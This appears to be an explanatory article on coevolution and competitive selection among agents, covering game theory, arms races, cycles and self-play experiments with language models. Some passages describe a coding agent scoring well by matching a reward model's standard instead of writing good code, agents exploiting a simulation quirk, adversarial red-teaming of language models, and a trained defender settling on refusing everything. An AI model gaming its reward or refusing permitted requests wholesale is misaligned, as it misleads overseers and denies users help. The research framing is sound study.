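# Coevolutionary fitness and runaway selection in populations of learning agents

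## What does it mean for an agent's fitness to depend on other agents?

Coevolutionary fitness is an agent's fitness in a selection process where the other agents change as well. An agent's *fitness* is the expected number of copies or descendants it leaves, whether it is an animal, a plant, a computer program or a neural network. *Selection* is the process by which some agents leave more copies or descendants than others, so that their traits spread. An engineer runs a selection process by keeping the best ten of a hundred programs, making altered copies of those and deleting the rest. Fitness is *socially determined* when it depends on which other agents are present and what they do.

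Some agents also learn, which adds a second process to selection. The *outer loop* is selection among agents across generations, and the *inner loop* is learning by each agent within its own run or lifetime. A *reward* is a signal in the inner loop that makes the actions before it more likely in future. For example, the outer loop made sugar taste good to children over many generations, and that taste is a reward that shapes what each child learns to eat.

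### A fixed test and a contest

Suppose the engineer scores each program on a fixed list of a hundred problems. A program that solves 70 today will solve 70 next year, whatever the other programs do. Its fitness may still change, because a score of 70 could put it in the top ten one year and not the next. If the engineer instead scores each program by matches against the others, the score itself changes when the opponents change.

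Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, calls the two quantities objective and subjective fitness and studies the gap between them in a simple game. In the game's most basic version, each agent is a number, and its subjective fitness is the share of a random sample of opponents with lower numbers. An agent at 0.6 facing opponents around 0.5 gets a perfect score. If the opponents rise to 0.7, the same agent gets zero without having changed. If the agent falls to 0.2 and its opponents to 0.1, its score is perfect again. A rise or fall in a contest score is therefore weak evidence that the agent itself has improved or declined.

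In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved teams of programs that attack or defend a simulated computer network. When only one side evolved, against an opponent with fixed rules, its performance peaked higher and stayed high for longer. When both sides evolved, the highs and lows were less extreme and both sides' results fluctuated. The experiments were small (ten controllers per population, six trials), though the pattern held across several algorithms. Defenders with lower peaks were not necessarily worse, because they may have faced better attackers.

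This second arrangement is *coevolution*, in which two or more populations, or parts of one population, change in ways that alter the selection on each other. Coevolution can be hostile, as with parasites and their hosts, but it need not be, as with flowers and their pollinators.

A contest against an opponent that never changes is a fixed test, and selection on it can produce agents that are good at beating only that opponent. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and altered the warriors, and selection kept the better ones. One experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Taken together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved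 warrior did so against only 27.9% on average, because each was good mainly at beating the program it had evolved against.

Their main method evolves each new warrior against all the earlier champions at once. This is a form of *self-play*, which means training an agent against itself, its past versions or close relatives. It isn't coevolution in the full sense, because the old champions stay frozen: they shape the selection on newcomers, and newcomers can't shape them in return. (Kumar and colleagues call the sequence of champions the outer loop and the search for each champion the inner loop. By the definitions above both are selection, since a warrior doesn't learn.)

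### How the fitter strategy changes with its frequency

The standard small example is the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals meet over a resource worth 4 units of fitness. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury costs 10. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Two Hawks each have an even chance of the resource and an even chance of the injury, so each expects (4 − 10)/2 = −3. The payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

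| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Let *p* be the share of Hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A Hawk expects −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 7*p*. A Dove expects 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − 2*p*. The two are equal when 4 − 7*p* = 2 − 2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4.

| Share of Hawks | Hawk's expected payoff | Dove's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
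| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 80% | −1.6 | 0.4 |

Which strategy is fitter therefore depends on how common each one is. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. The payoffs here are added to the animals' baseline fitness. If that baseline is 10 offspring and 10% of the animals are Hawks, a Hawk leaves 13.3 offspring and a Dove 11.8. The average is 11.95, so the share of Hawks in the next generation is 0.1 × 13.3 / 11.95, or about 11.1%. The share rises slowly until it reaches 40%, and falls back towards 40% if it starts higher.

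Selection has left the population worse off than a population of Doves, with everyone getting 1.2 at the resting point instead of 2. Hawks spread because a rare Hawk does better than the Doves around it, even though it lowers the payoffs of the Doves it meets and, later, of other Hawks.

The 40% mix is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If your opponent plays Hawk 40% of the time, Hawk and Dove give you the same average payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the general formula for the share of Hawk, which is the value of the resource divided by the cost of injury. This mix is the only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, although the entry describes it as the game's only equilibrium. One player always choosing Hawk and the other always choosing Dove is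 also an equilibrium, but animals that meet as strangers have no way to settle who takes which role.

In a *zero-sum game*, one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Hawk-Dove is not zero-sum, because two Doves both gain and two Hawks both expect to lose. In a symmetric zero-sum game, *f*(*x*, *y*) = −*f*(*y*, *x*), where *f*(*x*, *y*) is *x*'s payoff against *y*. The payoffs over all pairs in a population therefore cancel, so the average is zero however skilled the players become.

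*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) argues that when fitness depends on frequencies, evolution cannot in general be pictured as a climb towards higher fitness, because the objective changes along with the population. Selection may not be increasing any fixed quantity. Some populations settle down, as the Hawks and Doves do, but others never do.

### Opponents, judges and shared resources

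An agent's fitness can depend on others in at least three ways, and they don't all involve a fight.

The simplest way an agent's fitness can depend on other agents is through beating an opponent, as in Core War or the network experiments, where one agent succeeds only if another fails. People expect arms races in this kind of contest, with each side's improvement leading the other to improve in response.

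An agent's fitness can also depend on being chosen by a mate or a judge. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that rates the work. The test cases are fixed, but the reward model acts as a judge, and the agent scores well by matching its standard, whether or not that standard tracks good code. If the judge's standard changes in response to the agents it judges, changes in each can cause further changes in the other, which is the starting point for runaway selection.

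An animal's fitness can depend on the numbers of males and females in the population, as well as on what its potential mates prefer. The geneticist R. A. Fisher used this in 1930 to explain why males and females are about equally common, even in species such as the northern elephant seal, where most males never mate. If 20 males and 80 females produce 160 pups, the males average 8 pups each and the females 2, because every pup has one father and one mother. A parent with sons can therefore expect more grandchildren than a parent with daughters, even though many of the sons will have no young. A tendency to produce sons spreads until males are no longer scarce and the advantage disappears.

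Finally, an agent's fitness can depend on others because they share a limited resource. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) gives the example of trees in a forest. A taller tree catches more light and shades its neighbours, so taller trees become more common. Once all the trees are taller, each gets about as much light as before but puts more energy into its trunk.

These forms can overlap. In the scoring rule that Kumar and colleagues used, two units of fitness are distributed at a constant rate over a battle between two warriors, split equally between those still running. If one warrior crashes the other halfway through, it ends with 1.5 units and the loser with 0.5. The warriors share a resource, and each can get a larger share by eliminating the other.

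### The Red Queen

The best-known account of the consequences is the *Red Queen hypothesis* of the American biologist Leigh Van Valen. In 1973 Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record, a group's chance of extinction seemed not to depend on how long the group had existed. This was surprising because older groups should be safer if species steadily become better adapted. Van Valen's explanation was that the most important part of a species' environment is other species, which are also evolving. Other species respond to each adaptation with counter-adaptations, so all of them must keep changing and on average none gains a lasting advantage. The name comes from the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place. In *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, Van Valen later described the idea in terms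 of a shared resource, and preferred to measure fitness by the energy available for expansion instead of the number of offspring.

Biologists disagree about how often nature works like this. In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) note that critics have questioned the fossil evidence, but they find good support for the broader idea that conflict drives perpetual change, above all between parasites and hosts. They extend the idea to conflicts within a species, including those between the sexes. They think ordinary competition for the same resource is less likely to drive such change, because competing species tend to grow apart and then compete less. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) are more sceptical in *Reining in the Red Queen*. In their model of three interacting species, all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of outcomes. The Red Queen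 is probably best treated as one possible result of socially determined fitness, not as a law. Even when no one gains a lasting advantage, traits can still change, as when competing trees all grow taller.

### Selection rule, behaviour and goal

The word "competitive" can describe a selection rule, a behaviour or a goal. Under a competitive *selection rule*, an agent's success reduces the number of copies that others leave. Competitive *behaviour* takes something from others or sets them back. A *goal* is what an agent pursues across situations, as distinct from the score by which it was selected, and a competitive goal is to do better than others for its own sake. The trees are under a competitive selection rule and behave competitively by shading one another, but they have no goals.

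A tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980 shows how all three differ. Programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average payoff over all their matches. If this ranking were used for selection and only the top program were copied, selection would be competitive. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's last move. It never defects first and can't outscore its opponent in any single match, but it won the tournament because it scored fairly well with nearly every program.

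That result calls for some caution. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a later study of 195 strategies in which the successful ones were also "slightly envious". How nice a winning strategy can be depends on which other strategies are in the tournament. But Tit for Tat's success still shows that a competitive rule can select cooperative behaviour.

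A learning agent that has come to play exactly like Tit for Tat might want points, or it might want to rank first and have found that cooperation gets it there. It might want something else and play well because winners get copied. Or it might have no aim, only a few habits that happened to score well. Match records alone could not distinguish these cases. An experimenter could test what the agent wants by offering it a new move that loses it one point and loses every rival two. An agent that wants points will refuse, while one that wants to rank first will accept, harming both itself and its rivals, which biologists call spite.

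*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Alignment Forum essay, argues that in AI systems in general, quite different motivations can produce the same behaviour in training and then different behaviour once the system is in use. The original essay treats reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, as a kind of selection. Training strengthens whatever patterns inside the network led to rewarded actions, and it acts on those patterns only through the behaviour they cause, so any goal that yields the right behaviour survives this selection. The essay uses "motivation" as a way of predicting what a system will do, without implying that some part of the network looks like a desire.

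So a competitive selection rule doesn't determine what the agents it produces will want. We don't yet know whether it makes a competitive goal more likely than other goals, or under what conditions.

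## When does competition drive agents to grow more capable?

Competition can make agents more capable through an *arms race*, a sequence of adaptations and counter-adaptations between opponents. If foxes get faster, slow rabbits die more often and fast rabbits leave more offspring. Once the rabbits are faster, slow foxes go hungry and foxes benefit from becoming faster still, so both species can gain speed without anyone deciding how fast they should be.

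### Predators and prey

The biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs gave the idea its classic form in *Arms races between and within species* (1979). They did not claim that most evolution works this way, and they listed several ways an arms race can turn out. One side may drive the other extinct. One side may reach its best possible design and keep the other from reaching its own. Both may settle at a point where neither gains from a small change, as Dawkins and Krebs suggest for flowers and bees, or the two may cycle endlessly.

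Dawkins and Krebs also argued that the two sides often face unequal pressure. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal. Selection for speed should therefore be stronger on rabbits, which should tend to stay ahead. They called this the *life-dinner principle*.

The argument leaves out how often each animal takes part in a chase. Prey usually outnumber predators, so a given rabbit may seldom meet a fox, while every fox depends on hunting. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both effects into one model. Each predator attacks *a* times per unit of time and succeeds with probability *p*. Its death rate is a baseline plus *b*/(*ap*), where *b* measures how easily it starves. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small change in *p*. It is greater on the prey when

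*b* < (*ap*)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (predators' baseline death rate ÷ prey's baseline death rate)

Suppose that *a* is 1, *p* is 0.5 and the baseline death rates are equal. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on the prey if *b* is below 0.25. With ten prey to each predator, the threshold drops to 0.025. If *b* is 0.1, selection is therefore stronger on the prey in the first case and on the predators in the second. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle holds only when all else is equal, and that other differences between the species easily override it. In a second model, in which running speeds evolve, predators sometimes improve until every attack succeeds, but the success rate often settles at an intermediate level.

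### Why a matched opponent is more useful

Selection can favour a better agent only if its score differs from those of the agents it competes with for selection, and the size of that difference depends on the opponent. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, a mutation that makes a player 100 points stronger raises its expected score per game from 0.50 to 0.64 against an opponent at its old level. Against an opponent 800 points below that level, the expected score rises only from 0.990 to 0.994, and against one 800 points above it, only from 0.010 to 0.017. Over a few dozen games, chance would hide the two smaller differences.

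Learning in the inner loop has the same problem. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that led to more reward than usual, but an agent that wins every game, or loses every game, gets the same reward whatever it does.

Self-play avoids this by keeping the opponent close to the agent's own level. When one side happens on a change that wins more games, the change spreads. The other side then loses more often, so a counter to the new tactic brings a larger gain than before. Once a counter has spread, the first side has lost its advantage and faces a harder task than it began with. Researchers call this an automatic curriculum, or *autocurriculum*, because the tasks get harder without anyone designing them.

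Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, tested whether the opponent has to learn too. Four defenders guarded one end of a grid while an attacker sent units towards them, choosing each unit's lane, speed, health and weapons. Hill trained the two sides together for 500 games, then trained each side separately against an opponent that acted at random. The table gives the share of games in which each of four tactics appeared.

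| Tactic | Both sides learn | Only this side learns | Neither side learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defenders spread out to cover several threats | 92.6% | 13.2% | 0.8% |
| Defenders concentrate fire on one lane | 81.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Attacker sends units down opposite sides | 94.0% | 13.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker shields a strong unit with a tough one | 98.2% | 21.2% | 6.7% |

Defenders trained against the random attacker survived an average of 216 steps, compared with 19 for untrained ones, and needed little teamwork to do it. But a random opponent is both weak and unchanging, so we can't tell from the comparison whether its weakness or its lack of change limited what the defenders learned. They might have learned more from a strong opponent with fixed rules.

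### From sorting networks to hide-and-seek

An early computer experiment showed the problem with easy tests. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of steps that each compare two items and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He wanted to sort any 16 items in as few steps as possible. Human designers had cut the number from 65 in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations and scored them on random test cases. After the first few generations, nearly all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores did little to distinguish the better networks. The best one had 65 steps.

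Hillis then let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and its score was the number of cases that a neighbouring network failed to sort. When a flaw became common among the networks, parasites that exposed it scored well, and this kept the population from settling on a flawed design. The best network from these runs had 61 steps, one more than the best human design. Every network started with 32 steps that most of the good human designs share, which gave the search a head start. But the number of steps is a fixed standard, so weaker opponents alone can't explain the improvement from 65 to 61.

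In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures, including both their bodies of jointed blocks and the control networks that moved them. In each contest, two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to get control of it. A creature's basic score was 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂), where *d*₁ was its own final distance from the cube and *d*₂ its opponent's. Some creatures shoved the rival away and others covered the cube with their bodies. In some runs the lead switched between species many times as counter-strategies appeared, while in others one species led throughout. Because two opponents' scores always add up to 2, they can't show whether both were improving. Sims judged the results largely by watching them, and also played the best creatures from different runs against each other.

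The best-known later example used learning instead of evolution. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders earned +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

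At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. Some 75 million games later the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and within another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps at the far edge of the play area before they built. The researchers expected the sequence to stop there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulated physics by climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building.

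### Programs evolved against their predecessors

Digital Red Queen, the Core War experiment by Kumar and colleagues, has a better outside measure, the warriors people have been writing for the game since the 1980s. Each round adds one champion, evolved against all the earlier ones.

Within a round, the search keeps a grid of warriors sorted by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. Each cell holds the best warrior with that behaviour. The algorithm picks a warrior from the grid, has a small language model (GPT-4.1 mini) alter its code, and runs the result in battle. The altered warrior takes the cell for its behaviour if that cell is empty or the occupant has a lower score. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive long enough to lead to a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the search did worse, especially in later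 rounds.

The surviving warriors still split the points in these larger battles, with *N* points for *N* warriors. If ten warriors all last to the end, each gets 1 point. If nine of them crash halfway through, the tenth gets 0.5 for the first half and 5 for the second.

The specialists, each evolved against one human-written warrior, served as a baseline. On average, a specialist beat or tied 27.9% of the human-written warriors. Warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7%.

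Kumar and colleagues then ran the multi-round version from 96 different human-written warriors. They tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors and measured each champion's *generality*, the share of these warriors that it beat or tied without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each newcomer had to face only the previous champion. A short but changing list of opponents was therefore enough to favour general skill. One champion, which they chose as a strong example, beat 80.1% of the human warriors.

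The champions also grew more alike in behaviour across the 96 runs, as measured by their scores against all the human-written warriors, but their code did not. Birds and bats similarly evolved wings by different routes. The effect was weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Change within each run also slowed, partly because of the method, since adding one opponent to a long list of champions makes little difference to the task.

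Old champions also served as opponents for new agents, in a stored set that researchers call an *archive*. When new agents faced the full archive instead of only the latest champion, there were 77% fewer three-way cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Language models that set each other problems

Unlike the old champions in Digital Red Queen, which never change, both sides in *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) learn at once. "Teacher" models write programming problems and "student" models try to solve them. *PopuLoRA* compares this with an earlier method, Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which a single model does both jobs. In the paper's runs, the single model came to set problems it could already solve. Its success rate approached 100% as its problems grew simpler, and by step 100 some of them only multiplied a number by three.

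The main PopuLoRA experiment had four teachers and four students. All eight shared one 7-billion-parameter language model with fixed weights, and each trained its own small set of extra weights. A program checked every answer by running the code. Students received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.

A teacher lost a point for a faulty problem. For a valid problem, it earned the fraction of the student's attempts that failed, or nothing if they all failed. With eight attempts, the teacher earned 0.875 points for a problem the student solved once. Teachers therefore scored highest with problems that were hard for their student but still possible.

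The system also paired teachers with students of similar strength, using ratings from earlier pairings. Every ten steps it removed the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student and replaced them with altered or combined copies of higher-rated ones. The agents learned in an inner loop while an outer loop selected among them.

The lead alternated between teachers and students over the 200 training steps. Students' success fell when the teachers found harder problems, recovered as the students caught up, and then fell again. The teachers' programs grew longer and more deeply nested, with more branches and more variables, while the single model's programs shrank on all four measures. This growth suggests that the two populations were not just cycling through the same strategies, which could also produce an alternating lead.

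Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of programming problems and seven sets of mathematics problems that were not used in training. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, and the average over all ten sets.

| | LiveCodeBench | Average of ten tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 14.3 | 38.8 |
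| Single model doing both jobs | 16.5 | 42.3 |
| One teacher and one student: teacher | 16.6 | 44.9 |
| One teacher and one student: student | 17.3 | 45.4 |
| Four teachers and four students: teachers | 27.1 | 44.9 |
| Four teachers and four students: students | 27.4 | 45.5 |

The populations did better than the single model overall, but the paper's detailed results show the single model ahead on two of the ten tests, the 2024 AIME (a competition for strong school mathematicians) and GSM8K (simpler word problems). The main text incorrectly reports a gain on every test. The single model's average also has a spread of 3.2 points, about as large as the populations' lead. Each agent in the population got as much training as the single model, so the population as a whole used more computation.

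One teacher and one student did about as well on average as four of each. Most of the average gain therefore seems to come from giving the two jobs to different learners, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues also conclude. On LiveCodeBench, however, a gain of about ten points appeared only with the larger population.

### What keeps an arms race going

For competition to make agents more capable, opponents have to be close enough in ability that each side wins some contests. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, call it *disengagement* when one population pulls so far ahead that its members win every contest. The winners then all have the same score, as do the losers, so both populations drift.

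Cartlidge and Bullock showed this with a game between strings of 100 digits, in which the string with more 1s wins. Each "parasite" had two strings while its host had one, and a position counted as a 1 for the parasite if either of its strings had a 1 there. When parasites gained fitness from every win, both sides improved at first. In a typical run, they then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450 and fell back to the level of random strings. Cartlidge and Bullock also tried a milder rule, under which a parasite was fittest when its hosts won a quarter of their games. The populations stayed engaged, and even the parasites ended up with more 1s than under the rule that rewarded every win. PopuLoRA works in a similar way by not rewarding unsolvable problems.

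Well-matched opponents can still run out of new strategies to discover. Baker and colleagues think their hide-and-seek agents would be unlikely to go beyond the six strategies without changes to the environment, and fewer strategies appeared when they varied the environment less during training. An arms race can go further when the agents themselves can become more complex. The University of Texas at Austin's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo* describes two populations of simulated robots whose neural networks began with no hidden neurons and could add structure as they evolved. More sophisticated networks kept appearing for hundreds of generations. Each new dominant strategy had significantly more structure than the last, and there were no cycles in which a later dominant strategy lost to an earlier one it had surpassed.

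Finally, winning more contests makes an agent more capable in general only if its skills carry over to opponents and tasks it hasn't met. The Core War champions' skills did carry over to unfamiliar opponents, but the evidence from hide-and-seek is mixed. Baker and colleagues gave their trained agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and scored slightly higher on three tasks, including one that required locking boxes in an order they had to discover. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. When the task was to build a shelter around an object, they learned a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch and reached the same final score, even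 though they had built shelters throughout most of their training. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse them easily.

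## Why do competing populations often go in circles or stall?

Two populations can adapt to each other for thousands of generations and end up no better than they began. In some games every strategy has a counter, so each side keeps dropping strategies it will need again later. Populations can also stall, for instance when both sides settle into a routine that neither would gain by breaking.

### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

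Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock. A pattern of wins like this, with no overall order, is called an *intransitivity*. Male side-blotched lizards compete in the same pattern. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' territories to mate, and blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males out.

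Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors in a large population, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rock's expected payoff is *s* − *p*, because it beats Scissors and loses to Paper. Paper expects *r* − *s*, and Scissors *p* − *r*. The *replicator equation*, the standard model of selection in a game, says that a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population's average. The average here is zero, so:

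rate of change of *r* = *r*(*s* − *p*)

rate of change of *p* = *p*(*r* − *s*)

rate of change of *s* = *s*(*p* − *r*)

The proportional growth rate of the product *rps* is the sum of the three separate rates, (*s* − *p*) + (*r* − *s*) + (*p* − *r*), which is zero. The product therefore never changes, a known result that *The Replicator Dynamics of Zero-Sum Games Arise from a Novel Poisson Algebra* (2021) uses as its starting point. At the equilibrium, where each share is one third, the product is 1/27, or about 0.037. It is smaller everywhere else, so a population that starts away from the equilibrium can never reach it.

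Suppose 60% of the population plays Rock and 20% plays each of the others, so the product of the three shares is 0.024. Paper spreads because it often meets Rock, then Scissors spreads, then Rock again. Each strategy's share swings between 60% and about 13% forever. *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (2019) describes the same orbits using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. The divergence from equilibrium stays constant along each orbit.

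Separate generations make the population spiral outward, because the product of the three shares falls each generation. If every player has a baseline of 10 offspring, one generation from the starting population above multiplies Rock's share by 1, Paper's by 1.04 and Scissors' by 0.96, which multiplies the product by 0.9984. The three multipliers always average 1, and three positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal. Chance has a similar effect in finite populations, according to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). If Scissors dies out, Paper no longer loses to anything and eliminates Rock.

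Populations can cycle even when each player can mix its moves. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 players, in which each player had its own probabilities of playing Rock, Paper and Scissors. A player could have evolved to choose each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. But whenever one population favoured a move, the other gained by favouring the move that beats it, and the two went through a full cycle about every 40 generations.

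Simione and Nolfi (2019) explain in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* how predators and prey can cycle without sharing any strategies. Suppose predators use strategy A, which works against prey that use B. The prey switch to C, which defeats A, and the predators switch to D, which defeats C. If B defeats D, the prey go back to B, and the predators then go back to A.

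### Cycles from gradient learning

Neural networks usually learn by *gradient steps*, which are small changes in the direction that improves the score fastest. Two networks that learn this way can also circle each other. Take the game *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, in which one player chooses *x* to make *f* small and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = 0 and *y* = 0. If both players move at once, with step size *η*, then:

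new *x* = *x* − *ηy*

new *y* = *y* + *ηx*

Squaring both lines and adding them makes the terms in *xy* cancel, which leaves

(new *x*)² + (new *y*)² = (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²)

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + *η*²). With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times what it was at the start. It grows because each step runs along the tangent of a circle centered on the equilibrium, so the step always ends a little outside that circle.

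Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) used this game in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these systems, one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. If the game's players take turns instead of moving at the same time, they stay within a bounded distance of the equilibrium but still don't reach it.

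When the players take turns, the average of all their past positions approaches the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a similar result for a broader class of games, provided that some equilibrium uses every strategy at least some of the time. When both players move at once, the average also moves away from the equilibrium.

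Gidel and colleagues also studied *extrapolation*, in which each player predicts where both would be after the next step, then moves from its current position using the gradient at the predicted point. This multiplies the squared distance by 1 − *η*² + *η*⁴, which is below 1 for any step size below 1, so the players spiral inward.

That fix may help little in larger games. Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, tested a closely related method on versions of rock-paper-scissors. With three moves, the method cut the divergence from equilibrium from about 0.075 to 0.000005. With 100 or 1,000 moves, it made almost no progress within the allotted evaluations.

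### Separating skill from cycles

Most contests involve some general skill as well as some intransitivity, and a table of results can be split into the two. Suppose A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Rate each player by its average margin over all three players, counting a margin of 0 against itself. A's rating is (0 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1, B's is (−3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0, and C's is −1. Subtracting the rating differences from the real margins gives:

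| | Real margin | Difference in ratings | Remainder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B over C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C over A | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The remainder is a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that any table of margins splits in exactly one way into rating differences and a cyclic part. The cyclic part can hold far more detail than the ratings. With ten players, nine numbers determine all the rating differences, but fully describing the cyclic part can take 36.

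A single rating per player leaves out cycles in who beats whom. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if the log-odds of those probabilities have no cyclic part. An agent can therefore gain rating points while becoming easier for a particular opponent to beat.

A cyclic remainder doesn't prove that the players beat each other in a circle; to find that out, one has to look at who beats whom. In the example, the remainder is a cycle even though C never beats A. If A beat C by 1, the results would form a perfect ranking, but the remainder would still be a cycle, of size 5/3. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) gives a more extreme case, in which a related method splits a game with a perfect ranking into cyclic parts only.

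### Stalling without a cycle

Competing populations can stall through disengagement, in which one side wins every contest. If a predator is too slow to touch its prey, steering a little better gains it nothing. Shi and colleagues, who call this detachment, add that it can begin when one population evolves faster than the other. Experimenters can guard against it by adjusting the contest. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) gave simulated prey robots a top wheel speed of 10 radians per second and predator robots 8.5, to stop either side from always winning.

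In *over-specialisation*, a population gets better at beating its current opponents by giving up skills it would need against others. *DACE* (2026) describes this in safety training for language models, where an attacker model writes prompts to draw out harmful answers and a defender model learns to resist them. The attacker tends to settle on a few kinds of attack that earn high rewards, and the defender loses its resistance to the earlier ones. *DACE* measures the attacker's variety on a scale from 0, when all its attacks are of one kind, to 1, when it uses every kind equally often. It rewards the attacker for variety and retrains the defender on stored attacks.

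Populations can also lose a good strategy through mutation alone. In *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, Benford and Lehre (2025) show that once two populations have found an equilibrium, they are very likely to keep it for a time that grows exponentially with population size, provided mutation is weak enough compared with selection. If mutation is too strong, it spoils copies of the equilibrium strategies faster than selection can replace them. But weaker mutation also makes the populations explore less, so they may not find the equilibrium in the first place.

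A *mediocre stable state* is a poor arrangement that neither side gains by leaving. In *The Internet as a Virtual Ecology*, Funes, Sklar and colleagues found one in Tron, a game in which two motorcycles leave solid walls behind them and the first rider to crash loses. When they evolved players by self-play, most runs produced pairs that wound into tight spirals as far apart as possible. The players were in effect colluding, without any communication or plan. A player that approached its opponent before it knew how to trap it would probably crash sooner, so small steps towards real fighting didn't improve its results.

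La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, identified a similar problem in Self-RedTeam, a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. In their analysis, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and 0 or more for a safe answer, and the attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can score above 0. The defender then can't do better than refusing everything, and the attacker can't score above 0 against a defender that always refuses. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

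An ideal defender, which refuses only what it should and answers everything else helpfully, is also part of an equilibrium. Both players score 0 in both equilibria, because the attacker never sends the harmless requests that the two defenders would respond to differently. The training score therefore can't show which equilibrium the model has reached. A steady supply of harmless requests from outside the game would show this, since the attacker couldn't withhold them.

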